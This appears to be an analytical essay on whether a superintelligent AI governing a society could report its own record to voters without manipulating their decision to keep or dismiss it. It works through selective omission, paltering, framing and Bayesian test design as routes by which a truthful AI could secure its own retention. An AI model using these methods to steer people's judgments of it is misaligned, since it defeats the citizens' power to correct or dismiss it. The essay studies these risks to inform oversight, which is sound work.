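# Can a Superintelligence Inform the Public About Itself Without Manipulating It?

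## What is the question, and why is honesty not enough to answer it?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every intellectual task, including predicting how people react to what they read. Suppose one exists, works as its builders intended, and governs a society or advises its government, while the citizens keep the right to correct or dismiss it. We will call a system in that position a steward, and the citizens' decision to keep, change or dismiss it their verdict.

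To reach a verdict, the citizens have to know how well the steward has done. They learn most of this from the steward, because it runs the programmes, gathers the figures and understands them better than anyone else. So the steward chooses which facts they see, and in what words and order. The question is whether it can make those choices and still leave the citizens to judge for themselves.

AI safety researchers have long worked on a smaller version of this arrangement, the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button and does not try to prevent or cause the press. For a steward, the vote serves as the button. The paper then drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since people might want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when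 its actions would lead to catastrophe. Under that looser rule, a steward could argue for its own dismissal but not work against it. Neither rule settles what counts as working against a dismissal when the steward only reports on its record.

### Why the right to dismiss may be worth little

If the steward's own messages produce the verdict, the steward has decided the result, even though the citizens cast the votes. This worry goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which listed social manipulation among the "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging the courses of action that the AI wants. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially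 exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) applies the idea to law and politics, with consent as its example. Many acts that would be wrong or illegal without a person's consent are unobjectionable with it. A "super-persuader" would be a system so skilled in argument and rhetoric that it could bring almost any unaided person or group to accept almost any position or deal. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a world with such systems, consent could no longer make such acts acceptable as it does now, and people would need safeguards like those that already protect children. Perhaps consent should count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the transaction. A vote to keep a steward is a kind of public consent, so the same doubt applies to it.

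They also go through the reasons for letting people take part in politics. Participation brings in information, helps many different interests count, and may be good in itself. A superintelligence that could gather all the voters' scattered knowledge on its own would weaken the case from information. But a vote on the steward also serves as a check on it. Voters can provide this check without knowing more than the steward, but only if the result depends on how the steward has actually performed.

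A steward would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion to manipulate the public, because a shift of a few per cent is enough to change the result of a close vote. A superintelligence might not have such powers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the risks of AI, suggests that manipulation might be harder in the real world than in the laboratory because distributing a message often costs more than writing it, people lose more by being wrong, and competing viewpoints limit the influence of any one source. These are fair points about a chatbot or a propaganda campaign, but they apply less to a steward, whose reports routinely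 reach the public and whose critics must rely largely on its own figures.

In Bostrom's 2014 takeover scenario, the manipulator is a hostile AI that pretends to be nice until it is ready to act. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, later observed that even a fully well-meaning system must simplify, omit and emphasise to explain anything. The steward is a well-meaning system that must make these choices.

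### The ten-year report

Suppose a steward has governed a country for ten years. It has run 200 large programmes, of which 170 met their targets and 30 failed. One of the failures, an error in flood defence, killed 40 people, and the steward told the public about the error six weeks after learning of it. A vote on whether to keep the steward is near. The steward has to write a report on its record, and an ordinary citizen will read perhaps two pages of it.

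Two pages hold about a thousand words, or about five per programme, so the steward must leave out almost everything, whatever its motives. It could open with the 170 successes and mention the flood on the second page, in a passage on what it has learned. Or it could open with the 40 deaths and the six weeks of silence, and mention the successes afterwards. Every sentence in both drafts could be true. Suppose that most readers of the first draft would vote to keep the steward, and most readers of the second would vote to dismiss it. A superintelligence could predict this before publishing either draft, and it would then have to choose between them knowing how each would affect the vote.

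Some terms are needed to talk about this choice. Each comes with an example from the invented report.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the ten-year report (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Giving people facts that they lacked, in a form they can use | "An error in flood defence killed 40 people." |
| Rational persuasion | Changing someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that they can weigh | "170 of 200 programmes met their targets. That is a reason to keep the steward, and the files are open to anyone who doubts the count." |
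| Manipulation | Influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable | "The next flood season begins soon after the vote," in large type beside a photograph of the last flood |
| Selection | The choice of which true facts to state and which to leave out | The report gives the 40 deaths and omits the six weeks. |
| Framing | The choice among wordings or orderings that convey the same facts but prompt different reactions | "170 of 200 programmes met their targets" or "30 of 200 programmes failed to meet their targets" |

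The definition of manipulation given above is loose because philosophers dispute the exact one. Someone could defend the line about the flood season as a relevant fact, since the date does matter to a vote on whoever runs the flood defences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) asks whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion should count as manipulation. If it should, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anybody, which few people would accept. Other definitions depend on what happens in the person's mind. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and add that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language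 Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines it as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

Selection and framing are not necessarily manipulation. Any two-page report on 200 programmes involves both, and people disagree about whether such a report could be neutral. But selection alone might be enough to manipulate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nutrition information on food packaging, which may be completely accurate and still lead shoppers to choose by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste.

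The manipulation discussed so far is the everyday kind, which also includes guilt trips and flattery. Philosophers who write about free will use the same word for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, for example by brain engineering or total indoctrination. It features in an argument about determinism, which holds that the victim of such reprogramming seems to lack free will and that a person in a deterministic universe is in a similar position. A citizen who reads the ten-year report keeps her memories and values, and she can put the report down and vote as she meant to. So the doubt about her verdict does not depend on any view about free will. Few philosophers have explored whether everyday manipulation takes away a little of the freedom that global manipulation would destroy. That question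 would matter more for a steward than for a flatterer, since a steward might shape most of what people read about public life for decades.

### Two senses of honesty

In the narrow sense, honesty means saying only what one believes to be true. Both drafts of the invented report pass that test but would lead to opposite verdicts, so the steward cannot use it to choose which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues note that training a model to give true outputs can also backfire, by rewarding deception that is harder to detect.

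AI developers know that honesty in the narrow sense is not enough. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Under the constitution's standard of honesty, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes. It should also never create a false impression, whether through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" or other means. The constitution describes non-deception and non-manipulation as probably the most important parts of honesty.

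A steward that was honest in this wide sense would by definition not mislead anyone, but it might still not be safe to listen to. The definition doesn't specify which emphasis is misleading when the steward has two pages to cover 200 programmes. Also, a citizen who reads about the successes first and one who reads about the deaths first might finish with the same true beliefs and no false impressions, yet vote differently because different facts stuck. If something has gone wrong with their votes, a rule against false impressions does not catch it, so the constitution's separate rule against manipulation would have to. That rule refers to illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, which brings back the dispute about what manipulation is.

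The same gap appears in more mathematical work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design for corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction and shutdown from people. The design includes truthful communication, which removes the agent's incentive to talk a human into pressing the off switch for false reasons. This is useful, but it doesn't stop a steward from choosing which true reasons to give based on how they will affect the vote.

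### Why assume a steward that means well?

From here on, we assume that the steward never lies and wants what is good for the citizens. This sets aside the easier cases, in which the steward lies or plots to stay in power. Everyone would agree on what was wrong in those cases, and the practical task would be to catch the steward doing it. With a truthful and well-meaning steward, the only thing left to object to is the effect of its choices on the public, and it is much less clear what the objection is.

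Good intentions also give the steward a motive to steer the public. Suppose it believes, correctly, that its dismissal would leave the flood defences in worse hands and that people would drown. Then the draft that keeps it in office looks like the draft that saves lives, and the more the steward cares about the citizens, the more tempted it is to choose that draft. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. They argue that manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect a person's own deliberation. It does outcome harm only when it changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for that person. A steward that manipulated the public into the right verdict would do only process harm. It might not break the law either, because Akbulut and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation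 of people's vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely.

The same methods would have kept the steward in office even if it had been wrong about itself, so the vote would no longer test anything, even though the verdict was right and saved people from drowning. The steward's good results can't make up for that loss. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows formally that a system can respond to human control without benefiting humans, and can benefit them without responding to their control. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, suggests that the bigger danger from persuasive technology may come after people have solved alignment in some narrow sense, when they might still lack the philosophical competence to keep persuasive systems from spoiling their reflection.

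### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Can a superintelligence inform the public without manipulating it?" may be about whether, in principle, any two-page version of the ten-year report could inform the citizens without doing anything objectionable to them. The answer depends on what manipulation is and on whether any presentation of the facts is fair, and experiments alone cannot settle it.

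The question may also be whether the citizens could tell if they were being manipulated. A fair report from the steward would look much like a skilfully slanted one, and a slanted report leaves out the facts that would expose it. Bengio and colleagues report that manipulation is difficult to detect in practice, even in present systems. A steward could therefore be innocent of manipulation but unable to prove it, and citizens who dismissed the steward out of suspicion would not be foolish.

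Or it may ask whether a real system, built by the methods developers use, would inform people in this way. Assuming a truthful and well-meaning steward sets much of that question aside, but developers would still have to build one, and Bengio and colleagues warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating their users. The answer depends partly on whether trainers can recognise fair reporting, because otherwise they can't reliably reward it. Experiments with today's chatbots are evidence about what real systems do, but even if every chatbot built so far manipulated its users, that wouldn't show that a fair ten-year report is impossible.

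## How can a report that contains only true statements mislead?

Readers infer more from a report than it states. They assume that its examples are typical, that the writer would have mentioned anything important, and that a reply to a question answers it. These assumptions save time when the writer is cooperative, but they also allow a writer to create a false belief without writing a false sentence.

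### Omission and unrepresentative samples

Suppose the invented ten-year report covers the flood in two sentences: "An error in flood defence killed 40 people. The steward informed the public and corrected the error." Both sentences are true, but the steward waited six weeks before informing the public. Most readers would assume it did so within a day or so, because they would expect a report to mention such a long delay.

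A reader can sometimes protect herself by asking direct questions. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), a set of experiments on misleading people in negotiations, describes an earlier simulation in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask directly never learned of the fault. Anyone buying a computer knows that hard drives can break, but a citizen who has no reason to suspect a delay would not think to ask about one.

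An omission misleads when readers draw a conclusion that the missing fact would have overturned. So a writer who wants to omit only harmless facts has to predict what readers will conclude from the rest. A superintelligence could predict this far better than a human author, so it would have less excuse for a misleading omission, but it would also be better at finding omissions that mislead.

A report can also mislead through its choice of true examples. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines a news channel that reports an endless series of crimes by members of one group. Every story is true, and no presenter claims that the group commits more crime than others, but the choice of stories suggests that it does.

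Suppose the steward illustrates its record with ten of its 200 programmes. A random draw of ten would contain one or two of the 30 failures on average. The steward could instead pick ten successes, or ten failures, and describe each one accurately. Readers shown ten successes would struggle to tell from the page alone that the steward had selected them, because even a random draw would contain no failures about one time in five. A writer who can predict readers' reactions could also search for the most persuasive set among the roughly 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten programmes from 200.

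Printing totals such as "170 of 200 programmes met their targets" corrects a false impression of the success rate. But the fatal flood and a library that opened late each count equally as one failure. The totals also mean little if the steward set itself easy targets.

### True statements with false implications

Some true statements mislead because of what listeners take the speaker to mean. Tarsney gives the example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that the plan will raise everyone's. The statement is strictly true, because if everyone's taxes rise, some people's do. But listeners reasonably assume that a politician who meant "everyone" would have said so.

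Rogers and colleagues study paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passive, and from lying by commission, which uses false statements. In the invented case, suppose a citizen asks whether the steward has ever been slow to warn the public of a danger. The answer "The steward has published a safety bulletin every morning for ten years" would be a palter if the bulletins for those six weeks left out the flood-defence error.

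In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, which is what the buyer planned in the story. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and the researchers prompted them to ask directly about commercial plans. The buyer then told the truth, lied, or paltered with a line such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the students wrote down the lowest price they would accept, rated the buyer, and then opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plan.

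| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price accepted (average) | Trust in the buyer before the envelope (1–7) | Buyer's honesty after the envelope (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and the small differences between those two groups were not statistically significant. Trust before the envelope also did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so the sellers' satisfaction with the buyer was not evidence that the buyer had treated them fairly.

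The experiment with eighty students and a trained actor was small and artificial, but its effect on beliefs was very large. In a second experiment, 98 pairs of ordinary participants negotiated by online chat. When buyers were told to palter, 83 per cent of sellers wrongly believed that the plan was residential, compared with 38 per cent when buyers were told to answer honestly. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway, which partly explains the 38 per cent.

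Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, later faced allegations of data fabrication over other papers. Her four co-authors state who handled this paper's data on the Many Co-Authors page *Living #49*. Three report that Gino took no part in collecting any of it except for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth does not know. None of the results given here comes from that survey.

People seem to find paltering easier to excuse than lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Some could choose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter about how well the car had started in the cold. Of those offered the palter, 71 per cent used it, compared with 55 per cent of those offered the lie, even though the lie gave an 80 per cent chance of a sale and the palter 60 per cent. In the chat experiment,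 buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had dealt with rated it at 2.8. A steward whose only rule was never to state a falsehood could use the same excuse, and might sincerely think itself honest.

Fear of discovery could deter a palterer, because victims who learned the truth judged the palter almost as harshly as a lie. But those victims learned the truth from an envelope the researchers had prepared. If the steward holds the only complete record, nobody else may be able to reveal the truth.

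### Explanations that end the questions

A report can also mislead by giving readers a feeling of clarity. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues that people treat the feeling of understanding something as a signal that they have looked into it for long enough. They need a signal like this because nobody can investigate everything. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Someone who knows how to produce that feeling can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws in what they have heard.

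Suppose the invented report explains the flood like this: "A faulty sensor reported that the water was low, so the gates stayed open. The steward has replaced every sensor of that type." This gives a reader a cause, an effect and a remedy, so she feels that she understands. She may never ask why so much depended on one sensor, or when the steward found out. The explanation can stop her from asking these questions without giving her any false beliefs, so checking whether her beliefs are true could reveal nothing wrong.

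Nguyen is concerned with hostile manipulators who exaggerate the clarity of a belief system in order to spread it. A well-meaning steward could do the same by accident, just by writing as clearly as it can. Writing obscurely wouldn't help, since citizens would learn less and might give up. Warning readers about neat explanations may not work either. In *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) argues that the experience of clarity can in certain cases causally compel belief. These are philosophical arguments rather than measurements, so it remains open how often a clear report would stop voters from asking a question that mattered.

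### Accurate data that make people choose worse

A reader who never jumps to conclusions or stops too soon can still end up worse off after reading the truth. Suppose a reader must choose between two options. She expects a payoff of 1 from the first and 2 from the second. The true payoffs are 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she chooses the second and gets 2/3.

Now someone shows her a lot of accurate data about the second option and none about the first. Her estimate of the second falls from 2 to about 2/3, which is correct, while her estimate of the first stays at 1. The first option now looks better, so she switches to it and gets 1/2, which is 25% less than before. Yet her beliefs are more accurate than they were, and she reasoned correctly from what she knew.

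Her choice depended on how the two options compared, and her two errors had partly cancelled out. The data corrected only one of them. If she had received data about both options, she would have gone back to the second.

When citizens vote on a steward, they also compare it with whatever would replace it. Suppose they expect too much of both, but rightly expect the steward to do better. A report that disclosed all the steward's failures and gave no information about the alternative could lead them to vote the steward out, even though it would govern better. Or suppose they rightly prefer a human government. The steward could then stay in power by publishing a thorough and accurate study of that government's weaknesses and nothing about its own. If it chose the study because it foresaw this result, most people would call that manipulation. Checking that citizens know more after reading a report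 is therefore not enough, because full disclosure about only one side can leave them worse placed to choose.

### A test designed to win the vote

In the two-option example, the person did not know why she was seeing data about only one option. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can steer even a receiver who knows what the sender wants and how the sender chose the evidence. The receiver is "Bayesian", which means that she revises her probabilities correctly, according to how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. The paper's example is a prosecutor who tries to persuade a judge, but the same numbers apply to a steward and its citizens.

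Suppose the citizens think the steward is 30 per cent likely to be fit to govern, and will dismiss it unless new evidence raises that probability to at least 50 per cent. The steward designs the test but cannot fake the result. It chooses a test that always passes a fit steward and passes an unfit one 3 times in 7.

Of 100 possible stewards, 30 are fit and 70 are unfit. All 30 fit stewards pass the test, and so do 30 of the unfit ones. Half of those that pass are therefore fit, so a citizen who sees a pass correctly puts the probability that the steward is fit at 50 per cent and votes to keep it. The 40 that fail are all unfit. The steward wins 60 per cent of the time, although the citizens know that only 30 per cent of stewards are fit and that the steward designed the test to win the vote.

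| Test (invented figures, per 100 possible stewards) | Fit stewards kept | Unfit stewards kept | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Test that best serves the steward | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The citizens are right when they keep a fit steward or dismiss an unfit one. They gain nothing from the steward's test, because they would have been right just as often if they had dismissed every steward without looking at the result. Yet they aren't mistaken about anything, and they correctly believe that a steward who passes is as likely to be unfit as fit.

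Correct reasoning does not protect the citizens, because it only requires their beliefs, averaged over all possible results, to equal the belief they started with. Here they end up at 50 per cent in 60 per cent of cases and at zero in the other 40 per cent, which averages to their starting belief of 30 per cent. The steward can choose how the beliefs spread around that average. It puts as many cases as it can exactly on the 50 per cent line and sends the rest to zero. It loses nothing in the cases it sends to zero, since the citizens were going to dismiss the steward anyway.

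This works because the vote is all or nothing. If the citizens instead gave the steward powers in proportion to their confidence in it, it would get 30 per cent of the powers on average whatever test it used, so it would gain nothing by slanting the test. A higher bar would also help. If the citizens required 75 per cent confidence, the test most favourable to the steward would pass an unfit steward only 1 time in 7. The steward would win 40 per cent of the time, and the citizens would reach the right verdict 90 per cent of the time.

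A steward that wanted the citizens to dismiss it whenever it was unfit would choose the perfect test. But a well-meaning steward might believe that it governs better than the alternative even if the citizens would call it unfit. It would then want to win whether or not it was fit, just as the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Partial agreement about aims doesn't solve this, and Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the sender's and receiver's preferences closer together can even reduce how much information the sender reveals.

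The result rests on the strong assumption that the steward commits to a test in advance, the citizens know how the test works, and the steward reports the outcome whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where something like this holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider only randomised trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. The steward may even be free to conceal results, so long as the citizens know which test it ran and can verify whatever it reports.

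A steward might run its tests in private, so that citizens would not know which ones it had run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender of this kind. The sender designs its own tests, runs as many as circumstances allow and shows only the results it likes, but it cannot forge results. The receiver does not know how many tests the sender ran. The sender can still do as well as it would with full commitment if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response bad enough to deter the sender from departing from its plan. Dismissal is such a response for a steward that only wants to stay in office.

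In their scheme, with the invented figures, a coin toss after each test decides whether the steward has time for another. The steward uses a stricter test than before, one that passes an unfit steward only 3 times in 11. It repeats this test as often as it can and publishes a single pass if it gets any. The citizens know that it may be hiding failures, so they discount the pass and end up exactly 50 per cent confident that the steward is fit. The steward again wins 60 per cent of the time. Arieli and Stewart prove that this can happen as an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. They don't prove that it must happen, and a public with different expectations might leave the steward worse off.

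### Can sceptical readers force the truth out?

An older result in economics is more encouraging. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who already know the facts and can withhold some of them but cannot lie. They concluded that such a sender will disclose everything if readers are sceptical enough.

Suppose an inspector has given the steward's hospitals a score of 0, 50 or 100, which citizens consider equally likely. The steward can publish the score or withhold it, but cannot falsify it. If it always withheld the score, citizens would assume the average, 50. A steward with a score of 100 would therefore publish it to raise their estimate. Citizens who saw no score would then know it was 0 or 50, and their estimate would fall to 25. A steward with a score of 50 would therefore publish too. That leaves only 0, so citizens would conclude that a withheld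 score is 0.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for the whole ten-year report, citizens wouldn't need to worry about selection, because they could assume the worst about anything the report left out. But unravelling requires that publishing costs nothing and that citizens know the steward has a certificate, can trust it, and read it as the steward does.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He explained that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. Suppose the inspector had a one-half chance of never visiting the hospitals. Out of every six cases, three then have no inspection, and the other three have scores of 0, 50 and 100. The steward publishes the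 50 and the 100 and hides the 0, so citizens hear nothing in four cases out of six. In the three without an inspection, the expected score is 50, and in the fourth the score is 0. The average across the four is 150 divided by 4, or 37.5.

So citizens treat a steward with a score of 0 as if it had scored 37.5. A steward with a score of 50 still prefers to publish, since 50 is more than 37.5, and the pattern is stable. The steward that hides its 0 gains 37.5 points, which equals the combined loss of the three that have no score. Each of those loses 12.5 points, because citizens would otherwise have put them at 50. Citizens cannot judge more accurately by rating silent stewards lower, since three out of four have nothing to hide.

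Real readers are more trusting than Dye's citizens, who draw exactly the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

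Citizens would get little feedback of this kind. They might vote on a steward once every ten years, and they would learn from a silence only if somebody later revealed what had been withheld. If ordinary people in a laboratory could guess how receivers would respond to silence, a superintelligence could too.

### Silence about things nobody has thought of

In one respect, a superintelligence should make silence easier to interpret, because citizens would find it hard to believe that it had no idea how its hospitals were doing. If the chance that it has no evidence falls from 50% to 2%, the value of silence in the hospital example falls from 37.5 to about 3. Scepticism could work almost as well as Grossman and Milgrom hoped on any question that citizens know to ask.

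But citizens can assume the worst about an omission only if they notice it. In the hospital example, they know that there is an inspection and what the three possible scores are. They have no such list of what could be reported about a decade of government by a system that understands far more than they do. The steward might have worked out how many people would have died under each flood plan it rejected, or which of its successes will fail in twenty years. If the answers were bad and the steward left them out, citizens wouldn't notice, because they wouldn't know that such things could be calculated.

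The report's length also gives the steward an innocent explanation for most of the gaps that citizens notice. A fact may be missing because it was damning or because there was no room for it. This has the same effect as the missing inspection in Dye's argument. Citizens who assumed the worst about everything omitted from a two-page report would have to dismiss every steward, even the best possible one.

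Societies tolerate a lot of selective truth-telling in advertising and politics. Tarsney argues that they can tolerate it because people are roughly equal in intelligence and skill with words, which limits how much they can exploit each other by subtle means. It is much easier to take someone's life savings with lies than with carefully chosen truths. This might not be true of a system that could choose its truths far better than any advertiser.

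Citizens who cannot list what the steward might have told them could ask it for the list. Tarsney discusses a similar proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans and colleagues, in which users ask a truthful system whether its last statement was misleading, or whether a day of independent research would change their minds. A steward that never lied would have to answer truthfully or visibly refuse, and citizens could draw conclusions from a refusal. Tarsney thinks the idea is useful but insufficient. People often get no chance to ask, or don't think to, and a capable system might discourage the right questions by winning more trust than it deserved. It might also answer them misleadingly without saying anything false. In the land experiment, the sellers asked the buyer the right question, and 92 per cent of those who got a palter in reply still did not understand the plan.

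## Is any way of presenting the facts neutral?

Suppose the steward leaves out nothing that matters, and its true sentences imply nothing false. It still has to choose whether to write that 85% of its programmes met their targets or that 15% failed to. Readers often react differently to the two figures, even though each follows from the other by subtraction.

### The same facts in different words

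The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that Programme A would save 200 people, and that Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group read that 400 people would die under Programme C, and that under Programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programmes C and D are A and B reworded, but only 22% of this group chose C.

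Psychologists call this a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each extra life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so describing the options by lives saved favours the certain one. But 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so describing the options by deaths favours the gamble. University teachers and physicians showed the same reversal.

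Wording can also affect medical decisions. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients would survive each treatment, and others read how many would die. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% chose surgery when they read survival figures and 58% when they read mortality figures. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, by Tversky and Kahneman, notes that the effect was as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

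Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found an even bigger gap, 81% against 20%. They also found a likely reason for it. The mortality version said that of 100 surgical patients, 10 would die during treatment, 32 within one year and 66 within five years. These were running totals, but some students added them together and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. In a further experiment, they listed the deaths in each period separately, as 10, then 22 more, then 34 more, and the framing effect disappeared. The effect in the disease problem may be fragile too. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which it disappeared once the certain option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 not saved.

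So careful writing can remove some of the influence of wording, but probably not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor who gives both the survival and death rates must still give one first.

In the experiment most like the ten-year report, people playing supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. If citizens react as those supervisors did, "85% met their targets" will win the steward more votes than "15% failed to meet their targets". All these experiments used imaginary choices, so we can't tell from them how many votes the wording would change.

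### What a choice of words gives away

Tversky and Kahneman took framing effects as evidence that people are irrational, because two descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same choice. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, object that a reader may learn something from the writer's choice of wording beyond the facts it states. Two wordings are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if the reader can learn nothing relevant to her decision from the writer's choice between them.

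People choose their wording in systematic ways. In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white sides, and others had five black and one white. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Participants tended to report the color that had come up more often than they would have expected. In another experiment, participants read about either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one and then described its record to a manager. Both teams had the same success rate, but participants were more likely to describe the brilliant team by its successes.

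A reader who knows these habits can learn from how a government words its report. Suppose a citizen thinks an 85% success rate is as likely to be above the usual rate for governments as below it. Suppose also that governments with better rates than usual write about their successes 80% of the time, and governments with worse rates do so 40% of the time (the figures are invented). Of 100 governments that could have written the report, 60 would then write about successes, and 40 of those 60 would have better rates than usual. The other 40 would write about failures, and only 10 of them would have better rates. The citizen should therefore react differently to the two wordings, putting the chance that the rate is better than usual at two in three if she reads "85% met their targets" and at one in four if she reads "15% failed".

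There is some evidence that framing effects work like this. McKenzie and colleagues report that people who knew a lot about basketball were much less affected by whether a player was described as having "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. These people presumably knew what a typical player scores, so they had less to learn from the wording. But the wording of a medical question affected them as much as everyone else. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has properly established this explanation for the disease problem, where the same wording applies to both options and it is unclear why it would suggest that one is better.

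This partial defence of readers creates a new difficulty for a steward, because its wording is evidence only if it chooses words as human writers do. A steward that always chose the wording that won more votes would write about its successes even if 85% was a poor rate, so citizens could not infer from its wording that the rate was good. A citizen who still raised her estimate to two in three would be relying on a habit that had worked with human writers. A steward could instead follow the human custom and write about successes only when 85% was better than usual. Its wording would then be truthful evidence in its favour, but not neutral.

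McKenzie and colleagues also argue that framing effects need not be mistakes when a person's values don't settle which option is better. Suppose a citizen thinks a failed programme counts between five and ten times as heavily as a successful one, but can't be more exact. The steward's 30 failures then count as much as somewhere between 150 and 300 successes. It has 170 successes, so her values don't determine whether its record is good or bad overall. She might vote to keep the steward if she read about its successes, and to dismiss it if she read about its failures. Neither vote would go against her values, but if the steward chose the wording, it would decide how she voted, even if she were perfectly rational.

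### If influence is unavoidable, is it acceptable?

If every wording has some effect, a steward might argue that nobody can blame it for choosing one with a good effect. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a similar argument in *Nudge* (2008), a book about influencing people's choices without forbidding any options or changing their economic incentives. In their example, Carolyn directs food services for a large school system and has noticed that students tend to choose the food that catches their eye. She could arrange the food to make the most money, to help the students by her own judgment or by theirs, or at random. Whatever she does, some food will be easier to see. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she may as well choose an arrangement that makes the students better off.

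In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) call this the inevitability argument. It defends choice architecture, which means arranging the setting in which people choose with the effect on their choices in mind. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) repeats that choice architecture "cannot be wished away". Shops, menus, websites and ballots all have some layout, and the law is full of default rules that apply unless people agree otherwise.

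But much of what Carolyn might do is avoidable. Ivanković and Moles point out that she need not be paternalistic, since she could arrange the food for profit rather than for the students' good. She need not nudge either, because a nudge keeps every option easy to reach, and she could put the desserts somewhere else altogether. And people who know nothing about behaviour can set out food without thinking about how the arrangement affects choices. The only inevitable thing is that the arrangement will have some influence, which the critics of nudging never denied.

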